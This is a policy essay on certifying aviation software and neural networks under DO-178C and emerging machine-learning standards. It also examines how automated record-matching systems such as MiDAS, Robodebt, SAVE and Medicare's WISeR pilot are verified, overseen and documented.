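The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. The number therefore rests on a rough guess about 1960s aircraft. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an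 acceptable record, but it warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The FAA has also removed waste from this system. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised section 25.1309, no longer requires manufacturers to show that equipment works properly if it isn't needed for safe flight. A manufacturer doesn't have to prove that a seat-back screen plays films, but it must still show that the screen won't start a fire or disturb other systems. The rule also brought American requirements closer to European ones, which saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, and tightened the limits on hidden faults, which can go unnoticed until a second failure makes them deadly.

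### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

A manufacturer might prefer to skip the analysis and show that the software is reliable by running it. Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). After n failure-free hours, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The upper bound is the rate at which e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, or a failure rate of about 3/n per hour.

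To lower that bound to one failure in a billion hours, n has to be three billion. A single test rig would need about 342,000 years. All the world's jet airliners together fly about 50 million hours a year (Bishop, 2013, *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*), so they would need 60 years. One failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. The same bound applies to a safeguard's catch rate, so a safeguard that has caught 300 faults without a miss could still miss one in a hundred.

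NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that target, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

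Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent solutions. One is to fix each bug as it turns up and extrapolate reliability from the improvement. In their first example, finding the last bug that matters would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority's answer. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, the combined system, run every second, would fail about once in 93 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

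Faster computers have since reopened part of the question, because ten thousand machines, each running the software 100 times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but point out that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software's answers are judged correctly. If the simulator never produces low sun on a wet runway, even three billion hours of testing won't show how the software handles it.

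### Tracing every line to a reason

The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how people built the software in place of a measured failure rate. For systems too complex to test in every state, its guidance recommends development assurance, the use of methods that catch mistakes in the requirements, design and code. Development assurance calls for more rigour where failure would be worse. The usual method for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It is not law, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply.

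Developers refine system requirements into software requirements, then into a detailed design, and finally into code. At Level A, they must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect in the application, even if the code works correctly.

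Suppose one requirement is that the system sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. The code checks two conditions, and at Level A the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. That takes three tests. The warning should sound when the aircraft is low with the gear up, but not when it is low with the gear down or high with the gear up.

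Suppose a programmer added a line to silence the warning during maintenance and forgot to remove it. None of the three tests runs that line, so developers discover it when they measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have run. They then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes the same process of checking that the tests cover the requirements, then checking which code those tests do not run. A check of this kind could have found Knight Capital's unused Power Peg code years before it caused the loss.

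### Why a neural network does not fit

A very small neural network can do the same job as the landing gear code. One input is 1 if the aircraft is low, the other is 1 if the gear is up, and each is otherwise 0. The network multiplies each input by a weight of 1, adds the results and a constant, and sounds the warning if the total is above zero. The constant is −1 in a well-trained network and 0 in a badly trained one.

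| Height | Gear | Correct result | Well-trained network | Badly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up | Warning | Total 1, warning | Total 2, warning |
| Low | Down | Silence | Total 0, silence | Total 1, false warning |
| High | Up | Silence | Total 0, silence | Total 1, false warning |
| High | Down | Silence | Total −1, silence | Total 0, silence |

The two networks run identical code. Tests of the first and last rows run every line and produce both possible results. This satisfies even the Level A measure of coverage, because the code contains only one condition. Both networks pass those two tests, but one is wrong in half of all situations. For the hand-written version, meeting the same measure required the tests that would have exposed the error.

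Developers could test all four rows of such a small table, but not every picture that a camera might take. Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran 100% of a network's code. Tracing fails too, because training sets the weights automatically and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Calling the weights a data file doesn't solve this, because DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that such a file produces. That is practical for a short configuration table but not for a large network.

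Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to get a network approved under the existing standard. The developers train the network, treat it as the detailed design, and write the code from it. At Level D the objectives for detailed design do not apply, so the lack of tracing breaks no rule. The developers still test the network against written requirements, and it may not keep learning in flight. This is a sensible use of the rules, but it works only because a failure at Level D does little harm.

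*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) brings a neural network that reads airport signs up to Level C. Its designers used two networks of different types and left out code coverage measures because the results would mean little. Two networks are better than one, but the experiment with 27 program versions suggests that both may misread the same faded sign.

### Which parts carry the protection

Aircraft software has been far safer than anyone could prove in advance. Bishop assumes that testing can show a dangerous failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, and that an airliner has 100 critical systems. If the software failed that often, there would be about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year worldwide. When Bishop wrote, there were about 40 a year from all causes.

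DO-178C may deserve the credit, but so may backup systems, pilots, and the practice of fixing a fault after the first incident. Bishop estimates how much such repairs could contribute. In his example, one dangerous fault remains in the software, one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, and engineers have a one-in-ten chance of finding and removing the fault after each failure. Over five years of sales, with a three-month delay for each repair, the accident rate averages at most about 1.3 per billion hours, compared with about 100 without repairs. The inputs are guesses, and the first passengers run a higher risk than later ones. A neural network would benefit less, because retraining it to correct one error can introduce others.

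Littlewood and Strigini complain that there is little hard evidence that the recommended practices work, because the industry hasn't collected it. Reviewers also can't look up what each objective is for. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA, but they could not find the reasons for some objectives. The committee that wrote the standard had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why.

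The parts can still be sorted by what they need from the software.

| Part of the process | What it guards against | Does it need readable code? | What would serve for a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard classes and the ban on single faults | One fault bringing down the aircraft | No | The same rules |
| Written requirements and tests against them | Missing or wrong functions | No, but "recognise a runway sign" is hard to specify completely | A declared list of operating conditions, with tests for each |
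| Tracing code back to requirements | Functions that nobody asked for | Yes | Tracing training data to the operating conditions, which is only a partial substitute |
| Structural coverage | Behaviour that nobody tested | Yes | No accepted equivalent |
| Version control and problem reports | Unnoticed changes and lost fixes | No | The same, extended to weights and training data |

Measuring code coverage on a neural network is waste, because a developer can reach 100% with one picture and learn almost nothing. But networks can still have the unintended behaviour that coverage was meant to reveal. For example, a network may have learned to recognise a sign by the grass around it, even though grass is not part of the requirements. An agency that waives the coverage objective for networks should therefore ask for other evidence about unintended behaviour.

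The FAA has explored stating such aims directly, by letting a manufacturer argue that its product has a few basic properties instead of meeting every objective. In a version NASA published in 2019, one property is that any part of the product not needed for its intended behaviour must have no unacceptable effect. This wording keeps the purpose of backward tracing without assuming the product consists of lines of code.

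### The Boeing 737 MAX

DO-178C takes the hazard rating and the system's requirements as given. If they are wrong, developers can meet every objective and still produce dangerous software. This happened with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to the 737 MAX because its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The sensor failed on flights in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

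Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", according to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. That rating, two classes below catastrophic, allowed one such failure in 100,000 flight hours. It did not trigger the ban on single faults that applies to catastrophic failures, so Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor although the aircraft carried two.

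The rating relied on federal guidelines, which assumed that pilots would respond to the problem within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". CBS News reported that this finding appeared in six internal Boeing documents over several years, and that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers because no rule required it to. Another employee questioned MCAS's use of a single sensor. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, since a larger change could have required airlines to train pilots in simulators. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses that training in its chapter on MCAS, along with what it describes as a plan to downplay the system.

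The FAA might have caught the problem with the hazard rating, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Some delegation is reasonable, because the agency will never have enough engineers to witness every test, and an outsider can check later whether a test took place. The hazard rating is poorly suited to delegation because it is a judgement, a lenient one saves the manufacturer money, and it determines how strict all the later work will be. JPMorgan's validators faced similar pressure from the office that wanted its risk model approved.

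The FAA required MCAS to use two sensors before the aircraft could return to service, as KSL's *US House report* noted. If the sensors disagree by more than a few degrees, MCAS stays off. Congress also told the FAA to make manufacturers document how quickly pilots respond to failures. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew has to verify that the warning appears and that pilots will recognise it and can act in time. The FAA does not think anyone can yet reliably quantify crew error, so the manufacturer has to consult pilots and human factors specialists, and sometimes confirm their view in a simulator. A company that lists "the pilot will intervene" as the safeguard for an AI system should face the same questions.

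### Standards for trained software

Aviation authorities have kept DO-178C in force while an industry committee writes an addition for machine learning. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, set up the joint committee in 2019. It published an analysis of the gaps in existing standards in 2021 and opened a draft standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

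The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each branch of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The second proposal does not appear to have come out, since EASA (2026) listed only the first, along with a June draft of technical guidance, when it described its progress to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. The draft covers systems that keep working without a human user present.

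EASA accepts that nobody can fully describe a trained model by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. Its approach would instead have developers declare the conditions in which the system may operate and show that the training data represent them. Developers would also test how the model performs on new and disturbed inputs, and monitor it for drift in service. For a network that reads runway signs, they might use separate images of signs at night, in rain, in snow and with damage, some of them held out of training.

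This evidence is useful, but the 3/n bound applies to it too. If the network reads 30,000 independent test images without a mistake, its error rate could still be one in 10,000 images. A careful test can support using the network as an aid to pilots who can see the sign themselves, but not, by itself, using it for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

The FAA does not appear to have proposed equivalent rules. In a 2024 roadmap, it said it would move in steps and rely on industry standards where it could. It also distinguished "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. Approving learned systems first fits existing change control, because each new version can be tested before anyone flies with it. The FAA was also part of the group that helped draft EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training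 Framework*, so the two agencies may end up with similar requirements.

The seven-year wait for a standard holds back systems that could improve safety. A network that warns of another aircraft on the runway could save lives, and EASA acknowledges that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods can't. The Level D route helps by letting low-risk systems go ahead under current rules while the committee finishes its work.

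### Monitors that take over

A manufacturer can also limit what a network does. In this design, often called runtime assurance, a simple conventional program monitors the network and switches control to a simple backup when the network leaves a safe range. Developers build the monitor and the backup to the strict software level, so the network can have a lower level. The standards body ASTM International has had a recommended practice for this design since 2017.

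Suppose a network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second. The wheels can stray 4 metres from their track before they leave the pavement. The monitor measures the aircraft's position by satellite and switches to the backup when the aircraft is 2 metres off track. If the network is steering 5 degrees off course, the aircraft drifts sideways at about 0.9 metres per second, and the backup has 2.3 seconds to correct it. At 15 degrees it has less than 0.8 seconds, which may be too little. The designers therefore also need a hard limit on how sharply the network can turn the aircraft.

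The monitor doesn't depend on how the network works, so it can contain failures that nobody foresaw. It does need an independent measurement of what is happening, because glare that disrupts the network could also disrupt a camera-based monitor. It also needs a safe state to switch to. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but one that is about to touch down can't. Some functions have nothing simple to measure. To detect that a network has misread a sign, for example, a monitor would have to read the sign itself.

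Simplicity also makes the risk of failure easier to calculate. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, builds on a method that avoids having to estimate how often two different channels fail together. A channel with no faults never fails, so the pair can fail only if the simple channel contains a fault. Suppose the network fails in one case in 10,000, and engineers have good reason to be 99% sure that the simple channel is free of faults. The chance that both fail in a given case is then at most one in a million. Testing and analysis can support both figures, but one in a million is still far above the limit for catastrophic failures if such cases arise on every flight.

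### AI tools that write aircraft code

Conventional code written by a language model fits DO-178C much better than a neural network that flies the aircraft, because the standard depends on people being able to read and trace the code. A reviewer can trace code that a language model wrote for a landing gear warning back to its requirement just as easily as code that a programmer wrote.

When a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C requires developers to qualify the tool by showing that it can be trusted for its task. The tool must give at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. Holloway and Graydon explain that the requirements are strictest for tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, because those tools can insert errors, whereas a checking tool can only miss them. EASA similarly says that AI tools may not need qualification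 if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

That condition will be harder to meet as models write more of the code. Reviewers who read thousands of correct lines a week are likely to skim, and a manufacturer might let the same model write the code, the tests and the links to the requirements. If the model misinterpreted "gear up", its test would check for the wrong result, and the coverage report would still show 100%. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by having people write the requirements and expected test results before giving them to the model. For the most critical parts, it could also have the model produce a mathematical proof that the code meets its requirements, and check the proof with a small, separately qualified program. Neither measure would have helped with MCAS, because the requirement itself was wrong.

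## Checking a computer match before acting on it

Aircraft makers have to show that software is safe before anyone relies on it, but governments rarely require the same of software that searches their records for people who should not be receiving a benefit. This software compares two sets of records and flags the differences, and there are always some wrong flags. For many federal programs, Congress addressed this problem by requiring agencies to check a flag before acting on it.

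### What the 1988 act requires

In 1977 the federal welfare department began comparing welfare rolls with the government's payroll to find employees who were claiming welfare improperly. Similar comparisons multiplied in the 1980s, and Congress responded with the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, which amended the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law on how federal agencies handle records about people. The 1988 act mostly covers computerised comparisons that use federal records to decide who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover money. Congress did not have AI in mind, but the act gives incidental protection because a comparison by a machine-learning program is still a computerised comparison.

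| Step | What agencies must do | AI failure it can stop | How the failure can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement | State the purpose, the legal authority, the records involved and what is known about their accuracy; renew after 18 months | Use of data for a task they don't suit | Staff copy the last agreement |
| Independent verification | Confirm the facts behind the match, such as the amount of income and when the person had it | A false match, a wrong calculation or an invented fact | The second source repeats the first one's error |
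| Notice and time to contest | Tell the person what the match found and wait, usually 30 days, before cutting a benefit | Errors that only the affected person would recognise | The letter goes to an old address |
| Data integrity board | Have senior officials, including any inspector general, approve agreements and review programmes every year | Careless use for which nobody is answerable | The board sees paperwork, not cases |

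Verification matters most, because even an accurate program produces many false flags when few people are breaking the rules. Suppose an agency checks a million claimants, of whom 1% are ineligible. Its program flags 90% of the ineligible claimants and 0.5% of everyone else. That gives 9,000 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so more than a third of the people flagged were eligible.

The act already allows for cases where verification would be waste. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* describes two ways to comply. An agency can investigate the information manually, or, under an exception Congress added in 1990, a data integrity board can waive the investigation. The board can do this only if the data just identify a person and state what the source agency pays them, and it is highly confident that the data are accurate. The Social Security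 Administration (1997) included this exception in its staff manual. The exception makes sense because an agency that sends someone a cheque every month knows the amount better than an investigator would.

The paperwork for computer matches is easier to criticise than verifying each flag. In its 2014 review *Computer Matching Act*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies carried out the required cost-benefit analyses inconsistently. Officials also complained that agreements took a long time to approve and expired too soon. A longer agreement for an unchanged match would probably lose little protection, provided that staff still verified each flag.

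The amended *Privacy Act of 1974* exempts some matches of tax information and some law-enforcement investigations of named people from its matching rules. A model that scores people using a single set of records may also fall outside those rules because it doesn't match one set against another, but its scores can lead to accusations that are just as wrong.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the program could issue a finding of fraud. It also spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed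 to have hidden income. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff played some part. The two groups contained different cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate does show that involving a person doesn't guarantee that the facts are verified.

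By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. If an employee earning $50 an hour had spent two hours checking each of the 40,195 automated findings, the checks would have cost about $4 million. The checks would also have spared people the seized wages, and in some cases the bankruptcies, that followed a false finding.

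### Robodebt's averages

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Online Compliance Intervention, known as Robodebt, compared the yearly income on people's tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. Staff had previously asked employers for pay records when the figures disagreed. From 2016 the government mostly left it to recipients to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. If they didn't, the system spread their yearly income evenly across the year and billed them for the calculated overpayment.

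Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the year's income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the student appears to owe A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, but owes nothing.

Early in 2017 the government reported that about a fifth of the people who received a first letter had shown that they owed nothing. This figure, which critics called the error rate, counted only people who cleared themselves before being billed. It left out those who couldn't find old payslips and were billed on their averaged income. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts.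 It cancelled these debts without recalculating them, so there is no figure for how many people had been overpaid. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The 1988 act governed neither programme. Robodebt was Australian, and MiDAS was a state system that used state and employer records, whereas the act applies to matches that use federal records. The comparison is still useful because independent verification under the act includes confirming the period in which a person actually had the income, which a payslip can show but an average can't. Both programmes also held a failure to reply against people, which made notice nearly worthless for anyone who didn't get the message, didn't understand it or had no documents to reply with.

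### Citizenship checks since 2025

On 20 March 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which aimed to eliminate "information silos" in government. It told agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, and to rescind or change guidance that kept agencies from sharing them. An executive order cannot repeal the 1988 act, so agencies still had to verify matches, but they were now under pressure to combine data quickly.

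The clearest example is SAVE, or Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs. For decades, agencies had used it to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits, one person at a time. After a second order, on elections, in March 2025, DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, extended it to citizens born in the United States and let states check whole voter rolls at once. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a state uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, and the system returns a citizenship status or asks for more information. If the system cannot confirm a voter's citizenship, the state is to ask the voter for proof under the standard agreement.

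The main weakness of the match is that its data can be out of date. Immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so its records may still list them as foreigners. In internal documents from 2025, DHS staff warned that gaps in the data "could cause incomplete or false results". An agreement that met the 1988 act's requirements would have had to include what was known about the data's accuracy, and someone would have had to approve the match despite these problems.

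The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about 0.04% of the voters, but it is not the system's error rate, which the challengers complained the government had never released. Texas flagged 2,724 of its 18 million voters. In Travis County, a quarter of those flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026).

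One county is a small sample, and its figure is a minimum, because other flagged voters may have been citizens who had not yet shown proof. If a quarter of all the flagged Texans were citizens, that would be about 680 people, or 0.004% of the voters checked and 25% of the people the state would ask for proof of citizenship. Both percentages are accurate, but the second matters more for deciding whether to verify, because the state acts only on the flags. Verification would also have taken little work for Travis County's known errors, since the proof already existed. Instead, some eligible voters did not answer officials' letters and lost their registration.

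In June 2026 the district court set the overhaul aside, holding that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it in September, with three justices dissenting, so DHS can use the system while the case continues. The majority reasoned that the ruling prevented individual inquiries that the law allows shortly before an election. Justice Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the risk to recently naturalised citizens.

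These decisions leave open how far the 1988 act reaches. The League of Women Voters (2026) had argued that the agencies broke the act's rules on matching programmes, but the district court found enough other violations that it did not decide the point. Since the act is mainly about federal benefits and debts, a court might well conclude that it does not cover voter rolls. If so, the people in the country's largest new match would lack the protection that benefit claimants get.

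### Europe's limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, such as a computer match, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

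If a rule covers only decisions made "solely" by computer, an agency can avoid it by adding a nominal human reviewer. European data protection authorities therefore advised that a token reviewer doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Michigan's 44% error rate suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

Both the EU and the UK have moved to loosen the rule. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would rewrite Article 22 as a list of permitted cases and let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The UK has already gone further. Since February 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make solely automated decisions on most legal grounds, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them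 comment on it and contest it, and provide human review on request.

The British change removes some waste, because a clerk doesn't need to confirm a routine approval. But for refusals, it moves the human check from before the decision to after it, and only for people who ask. As Robodebt showed, this leaves people who don't ask without a check. A middle course would let software approve people on its own but require verification before it takes something away from anyone. The 1988 act comes close to this, since its verification and notice duties apply only to adverse action.

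### When a human check works

Requiring human oversight is the most common safeguard in AI policy, but the evidence for it is mixed at best. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. The promise of oversight also lets agencies adopt faulty systems and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable at all, and that its planned form of oversight works in experiments, before using either one.

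Research on automation bias supports much of this, beyond the example of the mammogram readers who followed false suggestions. *Automation Bias*, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, pooled results from studies of decision support and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In a flight simulation described in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while people with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it did not flag. A follow-up experiment by the same researchers found fewer such errors among people held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. So automation bias can be reduced, but a warning to "stay alert" is a weak remedy compared with holding people accountable for mistakes.

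Even a conscientious reviewer can fail to check matches properly when there are too many. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had compared diagnoses with a list of accepted tests and procedures, and the doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the process was for simple claims after treatment and did not deny anyone care. Doctors had still signed every refusal, so a rule that required only human review might have accepted the process.

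Green's objection has less force against the check in the 1988 act. A reviewer who sees only the software's verdict and the file it came from has to judge the case better than the software did. A clerk who obtains a payslip only has to read it, and doesn't need to know how the program works. The program's confidence also has little influence on a figure that an employer wrote down. This kind of check works for facts that can be looked up, such as income, death or citizenship, but not for predictions, such as whether someone will commit a crime, or for judgements, such as whether an operation is worthwhile.

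### Medicare's test of AI approval

Medical judgement is the hard case, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is now testing AI on it. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed prior approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies use AI to help review the requests. The software may approve a request but not refuse one, as Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* explains, and a physician reviews every case it doesn't approve. The design is sensible because physicians spend their time on the cases where a mistake would deny someone treatment.

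PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, rising to 84% after physicians at the contractor, Cohere Health, reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. Without their review, more than twice as many requests would have been refused.

These figures come from a March 2026 Washington Post report and are older than the government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency that runs Medicare. The figures and records often appear together, as in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), but EFF's September account of the first documents does not include the figures. EFF did cite the Post report in its lawsuit, as the trade publication Healthcare Dive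 noted.

The 58% is not the software's error rate either. A program that may only approve should send every doubtful case to a physician, so a high share of physician approvals may mean that the software is cautious. The figures also don't show whether the physicians were right to refuse the remaining 16%, or how many of the software's own approvals were for useless treatment. Private Medicare plans approve about 92% of requests, but a lower rate is to be expected under WISeR because it targets procedures that Medicare suspects are overused.

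The released records do give evidence about the conditions in which people review the cases. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money it saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, up to 20% according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). A company loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal. Medicare also adjusts payments for quality, but EFF found that a poor score cuts them by only 5% to 10%. On a $1,000 procedure, a company might earn $200 for a refusal that stands, or $180 with the worst quality score. The physicians in Texas approved most of the requests that reached them, which suggests that the incentive did not dictate their decisions. Still, paying companies for refusals might distort the reviews, just as paying a bank's validators for each model they reject would distort theirs.

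The number of refusals is unclear. EFF counted more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months, while Terzo gives 5,944 for two companies from the same release. EFF also found that one company, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved.

In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced a second batch of more than 800 pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. The batch includes Medicare's letters to four of the six companies, which Hanson (2026) described in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Medicare had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors. It told Virtix that some of the company's letters were blank or incomplete and that the company's pattern of refusals raised questions. A patient who gets no letter, or a blank one, cannot contest the decision, so the physician's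 review was the only safeguard left. Hanson points out that Medicare's letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

Delay is itself a harm here. Medicare wanted answers within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to happen within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to get approval. Part of the trouble came from a hurried start. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and planned to approve every request automatically until it was ready. That would have cost Medicare some savings, but it was the right way for the system to fail. MiDAS did the opposite, ruling against people when nobody answered.

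Medicare could test how well the human check works without slowing it further. It could draw 400 requests at random, including ones the software approved, and give them to doctors who don't work for the contractors and can't see the earlier decisions. This would estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the pilot's decisions differ from an independent doctor's. Doctors also disagree with each other, so two should judge each case so that Medicare can subtract ordinary disagreement from the result.

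## Keeping records that show what a computer did

Rules that require agencies to keep records rarely prevent a failure, but they often determine whether anyone can later find, prove and correct it. Because Michigan's unemployment agency still had its files, it could work out that 85% of its automated fraud findings were wrong and repay the right people.

### Prompts and outputs in federal agencies

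The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires American agencies to document their decisions, and they may destroy the records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* set out how the act applies to prompts, outputs and logs.

Whether using an AI program creates a federal record depends on what officials do with the material, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system for official use. An AI summary that serves as the official minutes of a meeting is probably a record, while search results that nobody acts on are probably not. A commercial chatbot is not itself a record unless the agency significantly modifies it.

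Some AI products can log every query and result, and users can often turn the log on or off. The National Archives considers a log that an employee keeps only as a memory aid to be a personal file. An agency's log of everyone's AI use is not automatically a record either, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. This saves agencies from archiving a lot of trivia. But the log gets legal protection only once someone uses it, and an investigator may need a log from months before anyone suspected a problem.

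Suppose a benefits officer asks a model to summarise a 200-page file. The summary wrongly states that the claimant resigned from a job, and the officer relies on it to refuse the claim. That reliance probably makes the summary a record. But agencies may destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record, once the later one exists. If the agency puts the summary in that category, only the original file and the refusal letter survive. An investigator could see that the letter was wrong, but not whether the officer misread the file or the summary was wrong. The investigator therefore wouldn't know whether to look for the same error in other cases. Running the model again might not help, because the supplier may have replaced it. Without the act, the agency might not have kept the file or the letter either.

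A rule could require agencies to keep the prompt, the output and the model's version whenever an official relies on a model in a decision about a person, and to hold these records until the time for appeals has passed. This would cover the failure in this example without the waste of keeping every prompt forever. The National Archives already gives a similar example, in which an agency may decide to keep the prompts it used to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act because staff may have to describe the search to a court.

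### Audit trails for drugs and devices

The FDA's 1997 rules on electronic records, known as Part 11 after their place in the Code of Federal Regulations, cover records that drug and device companies keep on computers to satisfy other FDA rules. The computer must produce a secure, time-stamped audit trail that independently records when an operator creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change may not hide what was there before, and the company must keep the trail for as long as the record.

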